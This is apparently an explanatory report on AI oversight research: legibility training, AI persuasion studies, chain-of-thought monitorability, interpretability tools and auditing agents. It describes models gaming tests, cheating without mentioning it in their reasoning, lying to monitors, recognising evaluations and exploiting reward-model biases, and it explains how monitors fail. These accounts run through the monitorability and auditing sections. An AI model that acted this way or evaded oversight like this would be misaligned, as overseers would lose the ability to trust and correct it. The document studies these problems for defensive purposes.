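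### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A model's solutions are legible to a checker if the checker accepts the correct ones and rejects wrong ones that look similar.

The OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answer to grade-school math problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model had written before this training.

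Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It has several rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier rates highly.

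In the version that worked best, the prover earns −1 for a solution that the verifier rates below the average for that problem. For a solution rated above average, the prover earns the difference if the solution suits its role and loses that amount if not. The sneaky solutions then give the next verifier harder examples to learn from.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. People judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately, although the training had used only a small model's ratings. The sneaky solutions became subtler and people caught fewer of them, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed.

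By the end of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions as easily as those it wrote before training. The model was much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than one the researchers had rewarded only for right answers. They call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. The loss may be tolerable for anyone who wants to advance oversight ahead of general ability, because the training improved problem-solving less than rewarding only right answers did. But a company in a competitive market has a reason to prefer the more accurate model.

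The game worked when between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power went into the verifier as into the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier's share was a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers, and research problems rarely have them.

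*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the legibility tax by using two models. The first, the solver, learns only to solve problems, and its weights are then fixed. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. Training the translator can't improve the solver, so the design looks like a promising way to advance checkability separately from problem-solving ability. Better checkability might still help research indirectly, because developers can use easily checked solutions to choose among many attempts. A translated solution also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer, only whether the answer is correct.

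### Explaining and persuading

Clear arguments and well-chosen facts make a good explanation, and they also help to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without knowing which, and rated their agreement again.

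| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with an unrelated chat (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

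The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The systems also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Participants rated the restricted systems about 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they had taught.

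The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims, true or false, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

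Checking so many claims is impractical. Participants in Si and colleagues' study took about two and a half minutes to judge a claim when given Wikipedia passages. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take about an hour and a half, while the median conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes.

The comparison with oversight is imperfect. The participants were online volunteers discussing political opinions, which mostly have no correct answer to check against, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The AI systems' effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, though this fading would be little help to an overseer who has to decide the same day whether to approve an AI system's release.

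*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the truth has an advantage. The researchers had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the true side. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. There were some signs that truth helps, though, since arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguments for one.

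If developers measure explanations by how convinced people are or how much people feel they have learned, developers therefore seem unlikely to make explanations more effective without also making models more persuasive. They could instead reward the difference between how often people accept a model's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A training step that raises these rates to 85% and 55% leaves the difference at 30 points, while one that changes them to 75% and 20% raises it to 55. Kirchner and colleagues' game uses a similar idea with a small model in place of people.

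That training also produces a model that can write subtle, persuasive falsehoods on request, because the helpful and sneaky provers in the game are the same model with different instructions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to plant flaws for training critics, but someone could also use it to deceive people. Similarly, a persuasive debater that helps a judge when it has an opponent would mislead the same judge when arguing alone as a consultant. Separating explanation from persuasion therefore depends partly on how people use the model, which a developer can't control after releasing it.

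### When explanations help

An explanation helps most when it contains something the reader can check without trusting the model, such as a verified quotation or a test they can run. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation with a single model as a series of such checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates. For example, if a check passes 20% of false claims and the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But three follow-up questions to the same model may not be independent, because it can answer all of them consistently from one false premise.

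Readers also need some ability to judge the answer themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the system got wrong. Explaining the system's answer raised accuracy on those reviews by about 5% over showing its confidence, but it did not do so on the other two tasks. The book-review participants may have learned to rely on the system less after seeing some obvious mistakes. Overseers could try to create the same wariness by mixing in answers they know are wrong.

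The value of an explanation also depends on the stakes. Si and colleagues' participants judged claims in less than half the time with an explanation, which is worthwhile if an occasional error does little harm. For important decisions, the researchers recommend reading the source passages. They also suggest showing the explanation when it is probably right and the passages when it is probably wrong, though this would require a model that can distinguish the two cases.

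Explanations are easier to check when they are selective. An overseer could ask for the two or three claims an answer depends on and check those, instead of reading 37 claims. Brevity alone does not protect overseers, because AI systems that wrote human-length messages, with about a dozen claims per conversation, were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

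## Reasoning that overseers can read

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and on hard problems the model may need it to reach one.

This follows from the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, in order. The results from the last layers can reach the early layers only through a token the model has written. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of reasoning. A problem with 500 steps, each depending on the one before, takes five passes through the stack, so the model has to write something down at least four times along the way.

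Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. The 41 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that people can usually understand this text because models learn to write by predicting human language. The Transformer's design guarantees only that the model writes something, so the words could in principle lose their ordinary meaning.

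A model may also write out its reasoning on tasks it could do without writing, simply because it tends to. That tendency is less dependable, since training could remove it. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself off its developer's computers, would take enough planning to require a chain of thought. They leave open whether all serious harms would require one.

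The way developers train reasoning models, which think at length before answering, is another reason to take their written reasoning seriously. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contrasts them with an ordinary chatbot told to "think step by step", which writes its steps under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless as the rest of its reply. If a reasoning model's score depends only on its final answer, it gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

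### A trace can be useful without being complete

Faithfulness is the extent to which a model's stated explanation gives the real causes of its answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program and writes in its reasoning trace, "The tests only try three inputs, so I'll return the expected values for those." It may have tried a proper repair and given up, or it may have learned the trick in training. Neither possibility appears in the trace, so the trace doesn't fully explain why the agent cheated. But it still gives a monitor reason not to trust the passing tests.

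A faithful trace can also be useless, for example if the model reasons in French and the monitor doesn't know French. Guan, Wang and colleagues give this example in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's 2025 results. They argue that overseers rarely need complete faithfulness, because they usually want to know something specific, such as whether the model will cause harm.

### What models leave out

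*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If a model switched to D when it saw the remark, the remark had probably caused the answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In most tests, the models mentioned the hint in a minority of the cases where they used it.

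This is good evidence that an overseer can't treat a clean trace as a full list of causes. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning and the model has no need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests in general for this reason, since the tests mostly use simple questions and do not separate what a model must write from what it tends to write.

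Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary use. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and offer plausible reasons both times. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar results from a study of three reasoning models, though the study used only one kind of hint.

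An incomplete trace may also mislead the monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's evaluation covers 13 kinds of test in 24 environments. In each one, a monitor answers a question about what a model did, and the researchers need some independent way to know the right answer. They use three:

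| Type of test | How the researchers know the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case |
| Process | Only a few known routes lead to the solution | A problem about a fast-moving particle that requires relativity |
| Outcome | They can check the behaviour directly | A coding task so constrained that only cheating can pass the tests |

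The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% and passes 90% scores 0.81, and random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that flags every case scores zero, whereas its F1 on R-Judge was 0.690. The score also does not depend on how often models misbehave. With 50 cheating runs in 100, the monitor that scores 0.81 has an F1 of 0.90. With five cheating runs in 100, its F1 drops to about 0.47, although it still catches 90% of cheating runs and passes 90% of innocent ones.

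Tests that use hints need an adjustment, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guessing among four options picks D 25% of the time. Given a hint pointing to D, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers, or 94%. But the researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, which shows that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%. They therefore give a monitor full marks on this part if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers.

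In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Letting the monitor think longer also helped more when it could read the chain of thought, which is encouraging for overseers who must use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. Giving the monitor the new chain of thought helped more than giving it only the new answer, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies. OpenAI is comparing this method with confessions.

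The monitors in these tests were all OpenAI models, which may read other OpenAI models' reasoning unusually well. No people took part, so the results do not measure how much a human reviewer would gain. Monitorability was low on a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes. In another test, where models could claim to have finished an impossible task, Guan and colleagues found lies that left no sign in the reasoning, probably because such lies need no step-by-step reasoning.

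### Why developers avoid scoring the reasoning

If a monitor can spot bad intentions in a chain of thought, a developer might want to penalise them in training. Suppose a model that works honestly passes a coding task's tests 60% of the time, and a model that cheats always passes. A pass earns 1 point. The developer now deducts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
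|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Under the penalty, the model earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty would work as intended only if the model couldn't cheat silently, because honest work would then earn the most. A developer usually can't tell whether the model can cheat silently, and if the penalty trains it to do so, the developer can no longer find out by reading its reasoning.

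Guan and colleagues tested the effect by rewarding a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the chains of thought became much shorter. When they instead penalised mentions of three particular topics, including cheating, monitorability fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, which they suspect is because those topics rarely came up during training. They ran few experiments and do not make strong claims, but the results suggest that a narrow penalty need not reduce monitorability broadly.

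The usual precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the models that grade answers, but this can fail through simple error. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed.

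Even when graders see only answers, training answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues add that developers may use monitoring to find and close loopholes in training tasks. The remaining loopholes will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them in their reasoning.

### A property to preserve

Developers can train critics, verifiers and honest reporting directly, but readable reasoning has mostly been a by-product of training models on human text and then scoring their final answers. Training for readability directly risks making the text look better to a monitor while the computation moves elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having any capable language model rate a chain of thought for legibility and coverage. These ratings are an easy way to track a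 decline in either quality, but a developer could also easily use them as a training reward, which would create that risk.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) provides the best evidence against a strict "preserve, don't train" view. Bakker and Anwar rewarded models for reasoning that carried information about their own outputs, without using a monitor or labelled examples. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a model's outputs are harmful, for example, its reasoning can carry anywhere from zero bits about whether an output is harmful, when it gives no clue, to one bit, when it always reveals the answer. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had deteriorated, and also in some whose reasoning was intact.

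The method is promising for repairing damage. But reasoning that only states the output, without its causes, would also be highly informative about that output. Such reasoning would help a monitor catch a harmful answer but would not explain why a model did badly on a safety test. It is also unclear whether the method works on the largest models.

Ordinary training sometimes improves monitorability. In OpenAI's two large training runs, monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through one run. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), such gains depend heavily on the training data. The gains came with closer attention to the prompt, but the answers did not depend more on the reasoning.

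On present evidence, it seems right to focus mainly on protecting the readability of a model's reasoning, with direct training as a possible way to restore it. Protecting readability also avoids the main problem with better critics, because leaving the reasoning alone does not add a new research skill and may mean giving up some ability.

### The cost of keeping it

OpenAI measured part of this tradeoff by building a family of models that varied a hundredfold in the computing used for the first stage of training. A small model that thinks for longer can roughly match a large model that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is much easier to monitor. But it uses more computing for each answer and is slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra waiting time.

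Changes to the Transformer could let models do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses looped Transformers, which can run numbers through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. A model that looped through its 100 layers five times could do all 500 steps of the earlier problem without writing anything. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the change seems to make models more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent.

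Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, because they can sell more capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

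Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them when choosing an architecture or a version to release. OpenAI has since released test data and code that other companies could use. Korbak and colleagues also warned that an unconditional promise to protect the chain of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

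### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference to shorter and less informative chains of thought. Much of the gap closes when Astra reasons at greater length, but some remains on certain tests. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

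Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, so hiding reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it readable.

OpenAI released Astra because it respected security and safety limits more reliably than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring, but a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

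Overseers can often detect a highly destructive act from a model's actions alone. Actions are much less informative when a model does poorly on safety research, because overseers can't tell whether the model tried and failed or held back. Losing readable reasoning would therefore do the most harm to the supervision of research that alignment depends on.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra had much more control. A forum post, *Astra is hard to monitor*, puts the chances "very high" that, within a year, monitoring models' reasoning will no longer serve its present purpose.

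OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, but it gives no date. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

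The decline could still be slow enough for readable reasoning to be useful in the meantime, especially if developers run models at high reasoning effort. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses beyond some limit, which it has not yet specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

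## AI help in reading the internals of models

Monitors of a model's internals read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each token, a Transformer keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations change with every token. Activations can hold information that never appears in the model's output, such as a guess about who the user is, but a person can't see that information by looking at the raw numbers.

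A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks a concept. In the simplest case, a feature has a weight for each number in the list of activations, and its strength is the weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose a feature for French text had weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two numbers and 0 on the rest. Activations of 3 and 4 would give it a strength of 5, and activations of 4 and −3 would give it a strength of 0. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few features in a large dictionary.

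### Labelling features automatically

A sparse autoencoder finds features without naming them, and it can find millions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already tried to automate the naming for neurons, the individual units of a network. They used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees texts that activate the neuron, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description, such as "words for royalty".
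2. GPT-4 reads other texts with only the description to go on, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations, mainly by their correlation. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "The king greeted the queen" are 0, 9, 0, 0 and 6, and GPT-4, working from a description of the neuron, predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is about 0.97. But if every king and queen in the test texts came from articles about chess, the description "chess pieces" would score just as well, and the researchers could not tell from the scores which description was right.

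A high score also doesn't show what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activated on all and only the texts that fitted their descriptions, and whether changing a neuron's activation changed how the model handled the concept described. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little effect.

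Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The method has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Asking questions about activations

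An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. To train one, researchers need activations with known contents. They might tell a model at the start of a conversation that the user is a nurse, record its activations later, and train the oracle to answer "What is the user's job?" from those activations alone. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on a wide range of such tasks and tested them on very different ones.

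An oracle's correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations contain a good deal of information about the text that produced them. The oracle may partly reconstruct that text and reason from it. It could then report that a model suspects a trick because the text looks like a trick. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and say that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. They also found that oracles are often vague or make things up. Their improvements to the training made oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

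An activation oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are made up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that uncertainty present in the activations may not show up in the oracle's stated confidence. Sampling several answers and keeping those that agree reduces the problem. Specialised training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that use a secret word internally but avoid saying it, and found that an oracle trained on such a model's activations can lose the ability to detect particular concepts.

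### Translating activations into text and back

Oracles learn only from cases where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs alone back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

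They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this reward favours readable or true text, so the two models could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the Anthropic researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries. In early experiments without that step, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers also paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

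Other tests checked whether the explanations were right. Before Claude Opus 4.6 ended a couplet with "rabbit", the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

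The method also helped researchers investigate a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, and often before any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

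The most important use for overseers may be detecting when a model recognises a test, because its good behaviour may then not carry over to normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the explanation of any token mentioned being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in one.

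The explanations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text the model was reading, but they have no comparable way to count errors in claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which are the claims overseers care about.

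The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reduced it by changing the training method, and also found that longer training improves some abilities while others stall or decline. Compute also limits the method, because each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens.

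### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reads activations without a second language model, so no verbalizer can invent details. Its method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to an activation would change the words the model goes on to write. The answer depends on the context, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. For each layer ℓ, they compute

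*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t,

where *h*_ℓ,t is the activation at that layer and token *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later token *t*′. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ, then applying the model's usual step for turning its last layer into word probabilities, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials.

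A further experiment showed that the model uses only a small part of an activation for these reports. The researchers split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made up of lens patterns, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens-pattern part worked on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked on 5%. With the lens patterns suppressed, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning.

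This is encouraging for overseers because the representations that are easiest to read also seem to matter for deliberate reasoning. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

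Most of a model's representations lie outside the part the lens reads, so the lens can miss a problem there. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A person or another model also has to interpret the words the lens lists. "Trick", for example, could reflect an intention to deceive or just a puzzle in the prompt.

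### Agents that look for planted behaviours

An overseer needs to know whether these readings help anyone find a problem. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced a test for this called the auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. The model was trained on invented documents describing 52 biases shared by reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of these biases and conceal this. The auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in the scoring.

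People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers used AI agents instead:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective in the 2025 game | 13% of single runs, 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | Worked in 88% of runs |
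| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game. Pooling the findings of several investigators helped because single investigators tended to fix on an early hypothesis. The results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used the game while developing the investigator. The red-teaming agent produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

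Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran the same game with a newer agent and found that the verbalizer's explanations let the agent succeed without access to the training data. The explanations helped it connect a bias to its cause, but not find more of the individual biases. The researchers had also changed the marking rules in a way that favours the new tool, giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued.

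In the largest test so far, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent then tried each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on every model. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, since a real overseer would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

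With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which did not look inside the model, raised this to more than 50%. One of them prompted the model to write the user's side of a conversation. For a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, this prompt produced openings such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", which set off the behaviour. Activation oracles were the best of the tools that read internals. On some models with a planted opposition to AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 0% to 88%, but helped less elsewhere.

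Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool's output often contained enough to identify the behaviour but the agent still failed. Agents tried a useful tool a few times and went back to chatting with the model, chased false alarms, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. Good tool output therefore did not guarantee better oversight, just as critiques do not help when human reviewers ignore them.

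There is little evidence on how much these agents help people. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person working with an auditing agent had identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two ordinary ones. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the sabotage models had not been trained to hide what they did, and the result does not show how well the person would have done without the agent.

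### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be much easier to read than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with their original versions. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the finetuning, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many goals, so it should leave weaker, more scattered traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well the tools work on a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers planted it, and Sheshadri and colleagues found the same for their agents.

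Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools for reading model internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. An automated system searched transcripts for odd behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and then edited the prompt to see which edits changed the behaviour. For example, if misleading parameter names caused the mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it. The system measured each edit's effect over 30 responses.

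Other agents then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, and others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of two target models, across three families of predicting agent and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

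The test differs somewhat from the situation overseers face. Anyone who can run a model can discover the effect of an edit by trying it, whereas overseers use these tools mainly when they can't check the answer. The behaviours tested were also simpler than a model deceiving a grader, and more elaborate behaviours might leave clearer traces. Karvonen and colleagues accept these limits, but they point out that failing on easier, checkable cases is not a good sign for harder ones. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Anthropic uses auditing agents in its assessments of new models, so the advice applies to real release decisions.

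### How far developers can advance this skill separately

The best evidence that skill at reading model internals can be advanced separately comes from comparing the same agent with and without a tool. An activation oracle raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88% without changing its general research ability. Reading activations is also a narrow skill, and there is no obvious reason why learning to recognise a user's job from them would make an oracle better at designing experiments. The published tests mostly measure how well oracles read activations, so whether the training affects their other abilities remains an open question.

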